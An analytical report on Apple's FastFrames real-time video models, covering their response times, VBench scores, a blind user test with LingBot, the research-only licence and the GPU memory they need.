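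FastFrames-S and FastFrames-L accept only text, so a user can steer them only by changing the prompt. When the prompt changes, the cached keys and values of past frames still come from the old one. *Block Cascading* reports that systems that generate video block by block have to recompute these entries, which causes delays of more than 200 milliseconds. It is unconfirmed whether FastFrames needs the same step, but if it does, a new prompt will take several times longer than 36 milliseconds to appear. The 36 and 158 milliseconds are best understood as the time needed to make the next frames, and LingBot's is the only reported time that starts with a user's action.

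### The slower models in Apple's comparisons

Apple compares each model with a slower one of the same size. FastFrames-S is about 7.6 times as fast as Causal Forcing++, and FastFrames-L is about 10.6 times as fast as Krea Realtime 14B, both on the same hardware. The abstract's claim that FastFrames matches a model "nearly 8× slower", which らぼまる quotes, probably refers to FastFrames-S, since it fits the 7.6 ratio.

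The ratios imply response times for the slower models:

- Causal Forcing++: 7.6 × 36 = 274 milliseconds, or about 0.27 seconds
- Krea Realtime 14B: 10.6 × 158 = 1,675 milliseconds, or about 1.7 seconds

The comparison with Causal Forcing++ is the cleaner one because both models contain the same generator, so the whole gain must come from Apple's additional networks and more efficient code. This gain should apply equally to latency and throughput.

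*Causal Forcing++* also reports a latency of 0.27 seconds, but that is the time to generate the first latent frame on an A800, a much older GPU, without decoding. The first latent frame takes four denoising steps in every version of the model, so the one-step, two-step and four-step versions have the same first-frame latency, although the four-step version takes far longer to generate each later frame. Runway argues that the time to the first frame is one of the most important measurements for a video model, gen-ai.news reports. For somebody already inside a generated world, the delay in the middle of the video matters more.

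The comparison with Krea Realtime is harder to interpret. Krea reports 11 frames per second on one B200 with four denoising steps, and a wait of "as little as 1 second" for the first frames. Apple reports that FastFrames-L responds 10.6 times as fast as Krea Realtime, which implies a wait of about 1.7 seconds for Krea's model. Krea may have given its best case, or Apple may have timed more of the process or used slower settings. Using Krea's 1-second figure, FastFrames-L would be about 6.3 times as fast.

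Much of that advantage comes from generating fewer frames at a time. Models trained with Self Forcing, as Krea's was, typically generate three latent frames together, which become 12 visible frames. At 11 frames per second, 12 frames take 1.09 seconds, so Krea's two figures fit a model of this kind. Such a model must perform four denoising passes on three latent frames before it can respond, which is equivalent to 12 passes on a single latent frame, while FastFrames-L needs two. This difference alone would make its response about six times faster, without a new decoder or a history network.

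The gap is much narrower for a viewer who only watches. FastFrames-L produces about 25 frames per second by the calculation above, or 2.3 times Krea's 11. The difference in passes would give almost the same ratio. If Krea's model uses one pass to update its cache, as other Self Forcing models do, it would need five passes for each latent frame, while FastFrames-L would need two and a run of the history network. Most of the large model's improvement therefore appears to come from needing fewer passes. The 10.6-fold figure is correct only as a ratio of response times, but 网易 presents it as a ratio of speeds, which could easily lead a reader to expect ten times as many frames.

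### Where the time goes

Apple's breakdown of the response time into denoising, cache updates and decoding is unconfirmed, but part of it can be estimated for FastFrames-S from the published speeds of Causal Forcing++.

The one-step and two-step speeds already suggested that updating the cache takes a full pass for each latent frame, and the four-step version fits the same count. With 21 cache updates included, the two-step version performs 4 + 40 + 21 = 65 passes for a clip. Dividing the time for 81 frames by the number of passes gives nearly the same result for every version:

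| Denoising steps | Frames per second on an A800 | Time for 81 frames (seconds) | Passes, with cache updates | Time per pass (milliseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.7 | 3.91 | 45 | 87 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 5.74 | 65 | 88 |
| 4 | 8.69 | 9.32 | 105 | 89 |

If cache updates are not counted as passes, the time per pass ranges from 111 to 163 milliseconds, but a pass should not take longer in a model that performs fewer of them. On an A800, the two-step generator therefore spends about 265 milliseconds on each latent frame after the first, including about 88 on the cache.

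Apple's history network seems likely to take over this update, but how much that would shorten the response depends on how the response is timed. A program can display finished frames first and update the cache while the player is looking at them. The update then delays a command only if the player presses a key while it is running. It always reduces the frame rate, though, because the next latent frame cannot begin until the update is complete. Decoding always adds to the response time, because the player cannot see the new frames until the decoder has finished.

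In Apple's B200 measurements, FastFrames-S completes two denoising passes and everything else in 36 milliseconds, so each pass takes at most 18. If passes took no longer than that in the original Causal Forcing++, its three passes would take at most 54 of the 274 milliseconds. At least 220 would be left, mostly for decoding, and Apple's new decoder would be by far the largest source of the speed-up. A pass that takes 88 milliseconds on an A800 would have to run 4.9 times faster to take 18 on a B200, which is possible because the B200's peak speed is about seven times the A800's.

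The other possibility is that Apple also made the passes themselves faster, for instance by compiling the code for the B200 or using numbers with fewer bits. In that case, the original passes could have taken more than 18 milliseconds each, and decoding correspondingly less. Apple's profile would settle this and help other teams decide which part of the method to copy first, since a decoder is much easier to add to an existing model than a different way of storing past frames.

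The new decoder cannot help FastFrames-L as much. If both models use the same decoder and Apple's timings include decoding, that step takes less than 36 milliseconds, because FastFrames-S takes 36 milliseconds in total. Even an instant decoder would then leave FastFrames-L above 122 milliseconds on one B200. To reach 50 milliseconds, Apple would have to make the large network's two passes much faster or, as it did, divide them among more GPUs.

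### LingBot and RealWonder

In Apple's modified version of LingBot, the delay between pressing a key and seeing the camera move fell from 827 to 52 milliseconds, a factor of 16. RealWonder became about 22 times faster, though its response times in milliseconds are unconfirmed.

At 827 milliseconds, the camera keeps going straight for most of a second after the player presses the key to turn. A delay of 52 milliseconds is just above Apple's target and within the range where people first notice lag. The user test described in the next section used these two versions. The number of GPUs used to reach 52 milliseconds is unconfirmed, so the result is difficult to compare with the others. The modified LingBot has 1.3 billion parameters, the same as FastFrames-S, which takes 36 milliseconds on one GPU and 14 on eight.

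Both speed-ups are larger than the 7.6-fold gain over Causal Forcing++, perhaps because Causal Forcing++ was already fast, with two denoising steps and one latent frame at a time, rather than because Apple's method suits these models better. The original LingBot is the same size, but its response time is three times what Apple's ratio implies for Causal Forcing++. If LingBot uses more steps or larger groups of frames, Apple could have gained a good part of the 16-fold improvement by reducing those, before adding any new network. Causal Forcing++ also presents a camera-controlled model that generates chunks of frames in four steps, and leaves a two-step, frame-by-frame version for future work. Apple's LingBot result suggests that such a version is practical.

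RealWonder's physics simulator runs at 30 frames per second, so it needs 33 milliseconds to calculate each frame of motion, however fast the video generator is. If one latent frame requires four frames of simulated motion, the simulator alone could take 133 milliseconds. A 22-fold improvement in the complete system would therefore be much more impressive than the same improvement in the generator alone, but it is unconfirmed which one Apple measured.

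The tests show that the acceleration works beyond text prompts and beyond the two models Apple released under its own name. They are weaker evidence about models built differently. A harder test would use a large controllable model, or one with a different kind of latent, for which Apple would have to train a new decoder from scratch. The 14-billion-parameter FastFrames-L is the only large model among Apple's reported results, and the only one known to need more than one B200 to get near the target.

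### Other real-time systems

The closest single-GPU comparison with FastFrames-L is an interactive model that Lin and colleagues at ByteDance published in June 2025, more than a year earlier. It has 8 billion parameters and generates 24 frames per second at 736 by 416 pixels on one Nvidia H100, the generation of GPU before the B200. Its reported latency is 0.16 seconds, practically the same as FastFrames-L's 0.158 seconds.

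By a rough measure, Apple still gets about twice as much work out of the hardware. FastFrames-L has 1.75 times as many parameters as the ByteDance model, its pictures contain 1.3 times as many pixels, and it performs two passes for each latent frame instead of one. Together these require about 4.6 times as much computation, leaving attention aside, while a B200 has roughly 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100. The delay is the same, however, so a player would not notice the difference.

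Other companies publish different combinations of figures:

| System | Parameters | Hardware | Picture size | Frames per second | Reported delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastFrames-L | 14 billion | one B200 | 480p | about 25 (calculated) | 158 milliseconds |
| FastFrames-L | 14 billion | eight B200s | 480p | about 89 (calculated) | 45 milliseconds |
| ByteDance's model | 8 billion | one H100 | 736 × 416 | 24 | 160 milliseconds |
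| Krea Realtime 14B | 14 billion | one B200 | unconfirmed | 11 | about 1 second |
| Runway Characters | 57 billion | four H100s | unconfirmed | 24 | unconfirmed |
| Kyutai's CADRE | unconfirmed | one H100 | unconfirmed | 20 | under 230 milliseconds |
| World Labs' Frameboy | unconfirmed | cloud GPUs | unconfirmed | up to 15 | unconfirmed |

Runway's model is four times the size of FastFrames-L. gen-ai.news' *Real-Time Video at Batch Size One* (2026) reports that Runway now needs four H100s to run it at 24 frames per second, down from eight. "Batch size one" means that the GPUs handle one user's request at a time. Serving several users together would use the hardware more efficiently but could keep each of them waiting. The 24 frames per second figure measures throughput. In a conversation with a generated character, the delay a user feels also includes the time the system takes to understand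 speech and decide on an answer, which a faster video model would not shorten.

Kyutai's figure of under 230 milliseconds covers more than some of the others, since gen-ai.news describes it as end-to-end latency. CADRE is a family of seven networks that compress and decode video, so the result also depends on the world model Kyutai paired with them. If Apple's 158 milliseconds covers only the model's processing time, a complete FastFrames-L system could have about the same delay as Kyutai's.

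World Labs, the company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released Frameboy in November 2026. It lets a user move a camera through a 3D world generated from a single image, and it streams the result from cloud GPUs to a web browser, according to 爱范儿's *突发：李飞飞最新AI成果发布，把世界模型装进复古掌机，单张图实时跑出15帧* (2026). At 15 frames per second, a new frame appears every 67 milliseconds. If the model finishes each frame before starting the next, generating one could take up to that long, which is over Apple's target, and the network adds further delay. But Frameboy's frame rate describes video streamed over the internet from a service open to the public, while Apple's results come from its own tests on B200s.

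Some systems advertised as real-time respond much more slowly than any of these. In September 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax and the hosting company fal.ai released H3 Max, which takes 3 seconds to generate a five-second clip with sound at 768p. DoNews' *生成速度跑赢播放速度，AI内容为何死磕“实时”门槛？* describes an endless live stream built on it, in which viewers type requests and the next clip is ready before the current one ends. If the system starts each clip as late as it can, a viewer's request takes between 3 and 8 seconds to appear, depending on when it arrives, which is fine for a live stream but too slow for steering a camera.

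Even measurements of the same model can differ widely. *Self Forcing* (2025) reports 17 frames per second for its model on an H100, with a delay of less than a second. *Causal Forcing++* reports 10.4 frames per second and a first-frame latency of 0.60 seconds for the same method on an A800, with decoding left out. The two frame rates differ by a factor of 1.6, which is larger than many of the gaps between competing systems. Ranking the models in the table would require running them on the same GPU at the same picture size and timing each one from a key press to a change on the screen, with presses at random moments. Apple's profiling tool could measure the model's share of that delay for FastFrames, but measuring the rest would require a complete interactive system with a player using it.

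## How good the video is: benchmark scores, sample clips and a user test

Apple claims that its models produce video that looks as good as video from slower models of the same size. By that claim, FastFrames-S matches Causal Forcing++, and FastFrames-L matches Krea Realtime 14B. IT之家 reports that Apple's models did slightly better in some comparisons. Both of the slower models are distilled from Wan2.1, so a FastFrames model could match its counterpart and still produce worse-looking video than Wan2.1. Apple's evidence is a set of VBench scores, a page of sample clips and a blind test in which people steered through generated scenes.

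### How VBench arrives at a score

To test a model on VBench, researchers normally generate five clips for each of about 950 prompts. Software then scores the clips on 16 dimensions. Seven measure the quality of the video itself: whether the subject and the background keep their appearance, whether the picture flickers, how smooth the motion is, how much motion there is, how attractive the frames are, and how free they are of blur and noise. The other nine measure how well the video matches the prompt, such as whether the right objects appear in the right colours and positions.

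VBench puts every dimension on a common scale and averages the first seven into a quality score, with the amount of motion counting half. The average of the other nine is the semantic score. The total gives quality four times the weight:

quality = (sum of six dimensions + ½ × amount of motion) / 6.5

total = (4 × quality + semantic) / 5

For two-step Causal Forcing++, with 84.89 for quality and 81.13 for semantics, the total is (339.56 + 81.13)/5 = 84.14.

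Under these weights, sharpness makes up about 12% of the total, the amount of motion about 6%, and each measure of how well the video matches the prompt about 2%. If a model's score for placing objects correctly fell from 80 to zero, its total would drop by less than 2 points. CausVid's semantic score is 11 points below Causal Forcing's, but its total is only 2.7 points lower.

### How close the scores are

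Apple's VBench scores for FastFrames-S, FastFrames-L, Krea Realtime and the Wan2.1 teacher are unconfirmed. Anyone with the hardware can compute the FastFrames scores with the VBench tool that Apple released. *Causal Forcing++* reports scores for the generator inside FastFrames-S and compares it with its predecessors. VisionReward, in the table below, is a separate scoring model trained on human ratings. Instruction following is the part of VisionReward that measures how well a video matches its prompt.

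| Model | VBench total | Quality | Semantic | VisionReward | Instruction following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CausVid | 81.33 | 83.98 | 70.72 | 5.741 | 12 |
| Self Forcing | 83.74 | 84.48 | 80.77 | 5.820 | 48 |
| Causal Forcing | 84.04 | 84.59 | 81.84 | 6.326 | 56 |
| Causal Forcing++, one step | 83.35 | 84.50 | 78.75 | 5.412 | 38 |
| Causal Forcing++, two steps (used in FastFrames-S) | 84.14 | 84.89 | 81.13 | 6.661 | 51 |
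| Causal Forcing++, four steps | 84.10 | 84.94 | 80.75 | 6.798 | 47 |
| One-step variant without few-step preparation | 80.54 | 80.97 | 78.84 | 1.101 | −14 |

Two-step Causal Forcing++ has the highest total, but only by 0.10 points over Causal Forcing. Its quality score is 0.30 higher, which adds 0.24 to the total, and its semantic score is 0.71 lower, which subtracts 0.14. Causal Forcing would lead if quality and semantics had equal weight. The two-step version also beats the four-step version by 0.04 points, although the four-step version ranks first on VisionReward.

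The researchers give one figure per model and no error bars, so a second run might change the ranking. The Causal Forcing row doesn't help estimate the variation. Its figures match those in *Causal Forcing*, a paper by largely the same group, to the last digit, so the researchers probably copied them instead of running the model again.

It is unconfirmed whether Apple repeated its own VBench runs. At the frame rates calculated from Apple's response times, one B200 could generate all the clips for a run in about an hour with FastFrames-S and about four hours with FastFrames-L, though scoring them would take extra time. Five runs with different random noise would give a fair idea of how much the total score varies by chance. Without repeated runs, a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 points between FastFrames and a rival is best treated as a tie.

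Apple left the generator unchanged, so there is little reason to expect it to make better video in FastFrames-S than in Causal Forcing++. If FastFrames-S is reported to be slightly better, the difference could easily be chance, or the new decoder might produce slightly crisper frames.

An engineer can test FastFrames-S much more sensitively than VBench does by sending the same latents through Wan's decoder and Apple's and comparing the frames pixel by pixel. If Apple's decoder lowered VBench's score for blur and noise by 5 points and changed nothing else, the total would fall by only 0.6. A similar test for the history network would start both versions from the same noise and measure how far their videos diverge over time, though some divergence would be harmless.

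FastFrames-L and Krea Realtime can't be compared directly in this way because Apple and Krea distilled their generators separately. The two models would produce different clips even from the same prompt and noise. Apple's claim for the larger model therefore depends more on benchmarks and viewers' preferences.

### What a VBench score leaves out

The last row of the table is from a failed experiment, which *Causal Forcing++* describes as producing severely blurred videos with almost no motion. Yet the model's total score is 80.54, 96% of the best in the table. That is less than a point below CausVid, a working model, and above the 79.70 of Apple's earlier STARFlow-V. Its semantic score is also slightly higher than that of the properly prepared one-step model, 78.84 against 78.75, although its VisionReward score for instruction following is far lower, −14 against 38.

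A nearly still video scores well on VBench because it doesn't flicker and its subject hardly changes. It loses points for lack of motion, but VBench weights motion so lightly that even a drop from 100 to zero on that dimension lowers the total by only 6.2 points. An unusable model can score 80 in total, and the best models in this comparison reach 84, so even a one-point difference is substantial. Showing that two models match in quality requires comparing their scores on individual dimensions, especially motion and sharpness, as well as their totals.

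Many VBench prompts call for little movement. *Causal Forcing* therefore adds 100 prompts with rich motion and complex actions, and a small study in which 10 people ranked videos for 10 prompts. On the 100 prompts, 68% of Causal Forcing's clips show substantial movement, compared with 64% for the newer model with two steps and 71% with four. If the researchers generated one clip per prompt, each figure has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so the differences are too small to rank the three models on motion.

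VBench also doesn't test whether a video is physically plausible. It measures whether motion is smooth and whether software can recognise the requested action. A ball that passes smoothly through a table loses no points for smoothness, and a program may recognise violin playing even when the bow doesn't touch the strings. VBench-2.0, a 2025 successor cited in *From Scores to Samples* (2026), adds tests of physics and common sense. The original VBench doesn't score the legibility of writing either.

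Clip length matters more for FastFrames than for a model that makes short finished clips, because people explore generated worlds for much longer than the test clips last. The clips in the *Causal Forcing++* comparison have 81 frames, or about five seconds at Wan2.1's usual 16 frames per second. ITBear reports that Google's Project Genie, for example, allows sessions of about three minutes. At the same frame rate, that would be about 720 latent frames, compared with 21 in each test clip.

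*In-Flight KV Cache with Clean Anchors for Faster Autoregressive Video Diffusion* (2026) tests longer videos, of 20, 35 and 65 seconds. Its method, FlashForward, skips the extra cache-filling pass and reuses the noisy keys and values from the denoising passes. This is faster, but appearance and motion drifted from one chunk to the next. To limit this drift, the model generates a few clean frames ahead of time as fixed reference points.

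Apple's history network probably replaces the same pass in a different way. Five-second clips may be too short to reveal any drift it causes, so the comparison with Causal Forcing++ should include videos of a minute or more. Apple's researchers list long-term consistency of generated environments among the things they want to improve.

Consistency in an explorable world also means that if a player leaves a room and comes back, the furniture should be where it was. A longer VBench run would miss this, because a model can produce a minute of sharp, smooth video and still show a different room when the player returns. Testing it requires a planned camera path that returns to its starting point, and therefore a model with camera control, such as LingBot. StreamEval, a benchmark from October 2026 with 660 test cases, is meant for streaming and interactive video, which is closer to Apple's intended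 use. Results for FastFrames on it are unconfirmed.

### The sample clips

Apple's project page has 22 sets of text-to-video clips from FastFrames-S, FastFrames-L and the slower models used for comparison. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi described four of the sets in detail in an article carried by NetEase (网易).

One clip's prompt asks for a camera descending toward a black sand beach, where sea foam forms the words "STAY CURIOUS", which must stay readable as the water moves. This is hard because foam has no fixed outline. FastFrames-S produced garbled letters, while FastFrames-L wrote the words correctly. Zhidongxi also preferred FastFrames-L's lighting, shadows and composition.

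In the smaller model's clip of a girl playing the violin, the bow is clearly away from the strings, and her face deforms as the bow moves back and forth. The face and the playing are steadier in the larger model's version. In the more complex café prompt, a woman slowly stirs her coffee, looks out of the window and smiles, while the camera moves in on her face and then pulls back to show steam, indoor lamps and rain outside. Both models followed the prompt, but Zhidongxi found the hair less detailed and the light less natural in the FastFrames-S version.

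FastFrames-L did less well on a prompt for an alpaca in colourful pyjamas dancing on a stage with its legs and tail swinging. The smaller FastFrames-S produced something that looked more like dancing, with the animal standing on two legs like a person, waving its forelegs and swaying from side to side. FastFrames-L's animal looked more like an alpaca, because it stayed on all fours and had clearer fur and fabric, but it mostly lifted its front legs and stepped on the spot.

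Reduced movement is a known weakness of distilled video models, so the alpaca clip might point to a wider problem with FastFrames-L. The clip might also be a reasonable interpretation of the prompt, since real alpacas don't dance on two legs. Comparing FastFrames-L with Krea Realtime and the original Wan2.1-14B on the 100 motion-rich prompts from *Causal Forcing* would be a good way to find out. If Wan2.1-14B's alpacas also step on the spot, distillation isn't the cause.

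Zhidongxi's descriptions compare the two FastFrames models with each other, so they are mainly evidence that a model with more than ten times as many parameters makes better video. Testing Apple's claim that the models gain speed without losing quality requires comparing FastFrames-S with Causal Forcing++ and FastFrames-L with Krea Realtime. Apple's page shows those pairs, but Zhidongxi reports only that their quality is comparable. The faulty violin bow could come from Apple's new networks, or the Causal Forcing++ generator might make the same mistake without them.

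Apple also chose the clips. If a model failed on one clip in three and a company showed the best of five clips for each prompt, all five would fail for only one prompt in 243, so a page with 22 prompts would probably show no failures. There is no evidence that Apple selected clips this way, and it did publish the clips with the garbled letters and the distorted violinist, which a company hiding faults would have replaced. But the smaller model made those clips, and their faults make the larger model look better.

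Even if the 22 prompts were a random sample and FastFrames-L made no visible mistake on any of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as 13%, at a 95% confidence level. The clips give almost no information about how often the model succeeds at a particular skill such as writing, for which Zhidongxi describes a single example. Other people can now test this with their own prompts, since the weights are public and Apple's model card links to a community demo on Hugging Face.

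### The blind test with LingBot

In Apple's user test, people moved through virtual environments with the original LingBot and with the version that Apple had accelerated. They did not know which version they were using and compared the two on four points. ITBear gives these results:

| Question | Chose the accelerated version | Judged them equal | Chose the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which responds faster? | 72% | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
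| Which is easier to control? | 47% | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Which is better suited to games? | 49% | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| Which looks more photorealistic? | 19% | 54% | 27% |

The number of participants, the tasks they performed and any significance tests are unconfirmed. It is also unclear what the percentages count. ITBear describes them as shares of participants, while IT之家 writes that the two versions tied on photorealism in most tests. If each person tried several scenes, their answers would not be independent, so the effective sample would be smaller than the number of answers.

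The number of answers needed for a reliable result is easy to estimate. If a share a of the answers favours one version and a share b favours the other, with N independent answers in all, the standard test of whether the gap could be chance is

z = (a − b) × √N / √(a + b)

and by convention a result counts as statistically significant when z is above 1.96. For responsiveness, 20 answers would be enough, even if everybody who did not choose Apple's version had chosen the original. The photorealism gap, 27% against 19%, would need about 280. An ordinary laboratory study with a few dozen participants could therefore settle the first question but not the last.

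Fewer than half of the participants chose the accelerated version on control and suitability for games. IT之家 reports that it came out ahead on both, so the original must have received a smaller share, with the rest of the answers neutral. Depending on that split, the lead could be clear (47% to 10%, for example) or could easily be chance (47% to 40%).

In the responsiveness comparison, 28% of the answers did not favour the faster version, which is strange because a 16-fold drop in delay should be obvious to anyone who taps a key and waits for the camera to turn. Perhaps many participants held down a key to walk forward and noticed the delay only when they started and stopped. If they used the models over a network, it would also have added the same delay to both versions, making the difference less obvious. Or some may not have paid much attention.

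Whatever the reason, this weakens the photorealism result. If some participants missed a large difference in delay, some could also have missed a modest difference in picture quality, so the 54% who judged the versions equal may include people who would have seen a difference under better conditions.

The blinding was also incomplete, because participants could recognise the slower version after a few key presses by its delay of most of a second. Those who enjoyed the quick response may have judged the faster version's picture more generously, which would favour Apple's version. Yet among those who saw a difference in photorealism, 59% preferred the original. This hints that the acceleration slightly reduces realism, but the evidence is weak without the number of answers.

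In Apple's test, people steered for themselves, so they probably took a different path each time and may have seen different things. To compare picture quality more fairly, Apple could record the key presses from one session, run both versions on that recording in the same scene, and show people the two videos side by side with the initial delay cut out.

The user test ran on the 1.3-billion-parameter LingBot, not FastFrames-L. It is good evidence that people notice the speed-up when they steer a small model, but it does not measure how FastFrames-L's video looks compared with Krea Realtime's.

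### Next to the leading video generators

All of these comparisons involve small or fast models. FastFrames-L makes silent clips that are shorter and lower in resolution than those from the best video generators of late 2026. *MAGI-2* (2026) presents a model from the Chinese company Sand AI that generates up to 30 seconds of 1080p video with sound, at 25 frames per second. A 1080p frame has 5.2 times as many pixels as an 832-by-480 frame. A full-length MAGI-2 clip has 750 frames, so it contains about 48 times as many pixels as an 81-frame clip at 832 by 480.

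MAGI-2 has 480 billion parameters but uses only about 28 billion at a time, twice as many as FastFrames-L. It reaches 1080p with an upscaler, an extra stage that enlarges a smaller video and fills in detail. Apple could add an upscaler to FastFrames too, but it would slow the response.

Generating 1080p video directly would also take much more computation. FastFrames-L would have to process 5.2 times as many patches per latent frame, and attention within each frame would need about 27 times as much computation because every patch attends to every other. Apple's researchers want to raise the resolution without slowing the response, but on one GPU the large model already misses their target at 480p.

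Part of the quality gap comes from the age of the base model, Wan2.1. Alibaba has since moved on to Wan 3.0, one of four models that DoNews compared in November. DoNews also tested Vidu Q4 Preview from ShengShu, which helped develop Causal Forcing++. In December, ITBear reported that Alibaba had released another model, HappyWan, which generates clips of up to 45 seconds. Apple's method could in principle speed up a newer model, but each pass would take longer with a larger network and higher resolution.

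The leading models still make some of the mistakes that Zhidongxi noticed in FastFrames-S. According to DoNews, people who use AI video in their work complain that a character's face changes from one shot to the next, Chinese text on signs turns into gibberish and noodles twirl unconvincingly around chopsticks. But these users expect more than five seconds of a single scene, so their complaints don't mean that FastFrames-L is nearly as good as the leading models.

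Independent rankings of video models mostly rely on votes. People see two clips made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and choose the better one. The results feed into an Elo score, a system from chess in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one side wins:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

MAGI-2 averages 1150.3 across four categories on the Video Arena, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while its preview version from August averaged 998.5. A gap of 151.8 points means voters would choose the newer version about 71% of the time. On Arena, which runs separate rankings, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on both video lists on 5 November, DoNews reports.

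FastFrames-L has no confirmed place in any independent preference ranking, and press coverage of the release mentions none. It would probably do poorly against models like these, because voters compare finished clips and response time doesn't count. A more useful vote would compare FastFrames-L with Krea Realtime at the same resolution, on prompts that neither company chose.

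## Who can run FastFrames-L, and on what terms

Anyone can download FastFrames-L for free, but a company may not use it in a product. Hugging Face lists the licence as "apple-amlr", short for Apple Machine Learning Research. Apple attached a licence of that name to another model in 2026 and used the same wording in 2025, so this appears to be its standard text for research models. It is unconfirmed whether the FastFrames-L licence matches that text word for word, but NetEase (网易) describes the same main condition, that the model may be used only for non-commercial research.

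### What the licence allows

Under the standard text, people may use, copy, modify and redistribute a model "exclusively for Research Purposes", meaning non-commercial scientific research and academic development. The terms exclude product development and any use in a commercial product or service. A university laboratory can build a driving simulator on FastFrames-L and publish its results, but a game studio that builds a prototype to see whether a game would work has probably broken the terms, even if it never sells anything.

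Researchers at companies are in a less certain position. The definition depends on the purpose of the work, not the employer, so an industrial laboratory could presumably test FastFrames-L for a paper. But the tests must have the "sole intent to advance scientific knowledge and research", and a company that also wants to know whether the method is worth copying has another intent.

The restriction also applies to any model made by retraining, fine-tuning or altering Apple's. People who share such a model must include the licence and an attribution notice, label the model as modified and disclose their changes. It is less clear whether the restriction covers a new model trained to imitate clips from FastFrames-L, because that kind of distillation doesn't change Apple's weights and the definition of a derivative doesn't mention generated video. But generating the training clips would still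 be a use of FastFrames-L, so it would have to be for research.

The licence does not set out who owns the generated videos. Apple supplies them "as is", with no warranty that they don't infringe other people's rights, and leaves the user to decide whether they are suitable. An advertiser who makes a clip with FastFrames-L breaches the licence by using the model commercially, whoever owns the clip. If a researcher makes the clip in a genuine experiment and an advertiser later finds and uses it, it is much less clear whether that use breaches the licence.

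Apple can end the permission if a user breaches the terms, and the user must then delete every copy. The opening grant also calls the permission "revocable", which might let Apple withdraw it from a user who has followed the terms. The text adds to the uncertainty by referring to an arbitration clause that it doesn't contain. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for a business than for a doctoral student.

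Alibaba's terms for the base model are far looser. Its video team's model card, Wan-AI's *Wan2.1-T2V-14B* (2025), puts the weights under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence.

| | Apple's research licence | Apache 2.0, as used for Wan2.1-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial use | forbidden | allowed |
| Modified versions | research only | any purpose |
| Patent rights | none granted | contributors license the patents that their contributions require |
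| Generated videos | no rule on ownership | Alibaba claims no rights |
| Withdrawal | after a breach, perhaps at other times | irrevocable, though patent rights end for a user who sues over patents |

Apache 2.0 also lets people release modified versions under stricter terms if they keep the original notices, so Apple could put a research-only licence on a model derived from Alibaba's. Developers who want to sell a product can distil Wan2.1-14B themselves, but they can't use Apple's weights.

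Weights published under terms like Apple's are usually called open-weight. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition most of the software industry follows, requires an open-source licence to allow every kind of use, including business use. NetEase's headline still calls FastFrames open source, and Apple has used the term just as loosely. The model card for *STARFlow*, an earlier Apple image and video release with the same apple-amlr tag, calls it an "official open source release".

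A much milder Apple licence had already fallen short of open source. Meeker (2024), in *Apple Releases an Almost Open Source AI Model*, called it a near-miss because Apple granted rights under copyright but apparently kept the right to sue over patents. Apple's research licence also withholds patent rights, and its ban on commercial use takes it much further from open source. Meeker doubted that patents could cover a trained model, since US law doesn't allow them for inventions created without a human author. But human engineers presumably devised Apple's method of processing past frames, so a company that rebuilt the method from the paper would still need to check for patents. Whether Apple has applied for any is unconfirmed, as are the terms for the code on GitHub.

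### Memory and GPUs

For somebody who meets the licence terms, the next obstacle is memory. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights of FastFrames-L take up 28 GB. The key-value cache can take up about as much again. Wan-AI lists 40 layers for the 14-billion-parameter model, and each layer works with 5,120 numbers per patch. If FastFrames-L keeps that structure and stores a 16-bit key and value for every patch, one latent frame requires

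1,560 patches × 40 layers × 2 × 5,120 numbers × 2 bytes = 1.28 GB

The 21 latent frames of a five-second clip then need 27 GB of memory. A three-minute session, with about 720 latent frames, would need 920 GB, so a program for exploring generated worlds has to discard or compress most of the earlier frames. Apple's history network may already store less than this, but its memory use is unconfirmed.

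Wan2.1 also uses a separate network, the text encoder, to turn the prompt into numbers, and both FastFrames models probably inherited it.

| | FastFrames-L | FastFrames-S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights at 16 bits | 28 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Cache for 21 latent frames | 27 GB | 6 GB |
| Text encoder | 11 GB | 11 GB |
| Total before the decoder, history network and working memory | 66 GB | 20 GB |

By this estimate, FastFrames-L should fit on an Nvidia H100 with 80 GB and leave plenty of room on a B200. An RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card with 24 GB, can't hold even the weights. FastFrames-S probably fits on that card, especially if the text encoder stays in the computer's main memory, since the encoder only has to run when the prompt changes. Wan-AI reports that the original 1.3-billion-parameter model needs 8.19 GB and takes about four minutes to make a five-second clip on a 4090. FastFrames-S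 performs far fewer passes, but its speed on a gaming card is unconfirmed.

Wan2.1's software can also keep the main network in the computer's memory and copy it to the GPU when needed. This works for someone willing to wait for a finished clip, but it is far too slow for interactive use. Copying 28 GB over a connection that carries 64 GB per second takes 0.44 seconds, nearly three times the entire response time of FastFrames-L on one B200.

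One B200 has enough memory to run FastFrames-L, and the 45-millisecond result uses eight for speed. Eight B200s running separate copies could serve eight players at about 25 frames per second each. Running one copy together, they would produce about 89 frames per second, enough for three players at 24 frames per second if the players took turns. The faster response therefore costs at least 2.7 times as much per player at any rental price, and eight times as much if one player has all eight GPUs. When players take turns, one player's command also sometimes waits behind another player's frames.

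### What outsiders can check

Apple published enough for other people to test most of its main claims. A laboratory with the profiling tool could repeat the 36- and 158-millisecond measurements on a single B200, and the other two on a machine with eight. Timing Causal Forcing++ and Krea Realtime on the same machine as FastFrames-L would be more useful, because Apple's speed-up ratios depend as much on how it ran the slower models as on how it ran its own. VBench scores are easier to check, since they don't depend on the GPU's speed.

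LingBot is the best candidate for an outside test of interactive use. Apple's release includes a demonstration with the accelerated version of LingBot, so researchers could film the keyboard and screen together and count the frames between a key press and the camera's movement. They could also repeat the blind user test and report the number of participants. The contents list of Apple's model card has no section on RealWonder, and I could not confirm whether Apple released the accelerated version of that model. Without it, researchers would have to apply the method to RealWonder again to check the 22-fold speed-up.

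Retraining FastFrames-S is more realistic for a university because only the two extra networks need training, whereas retraining FastFrames-L means distilling a 14-billion-parameter model again. It is unconfirmed whether Apple published the prompts and clips it used. If it did not, a laboratory could still test the method, but it could not expect to get the same model, and a small difference in scores would be hard to interpret.

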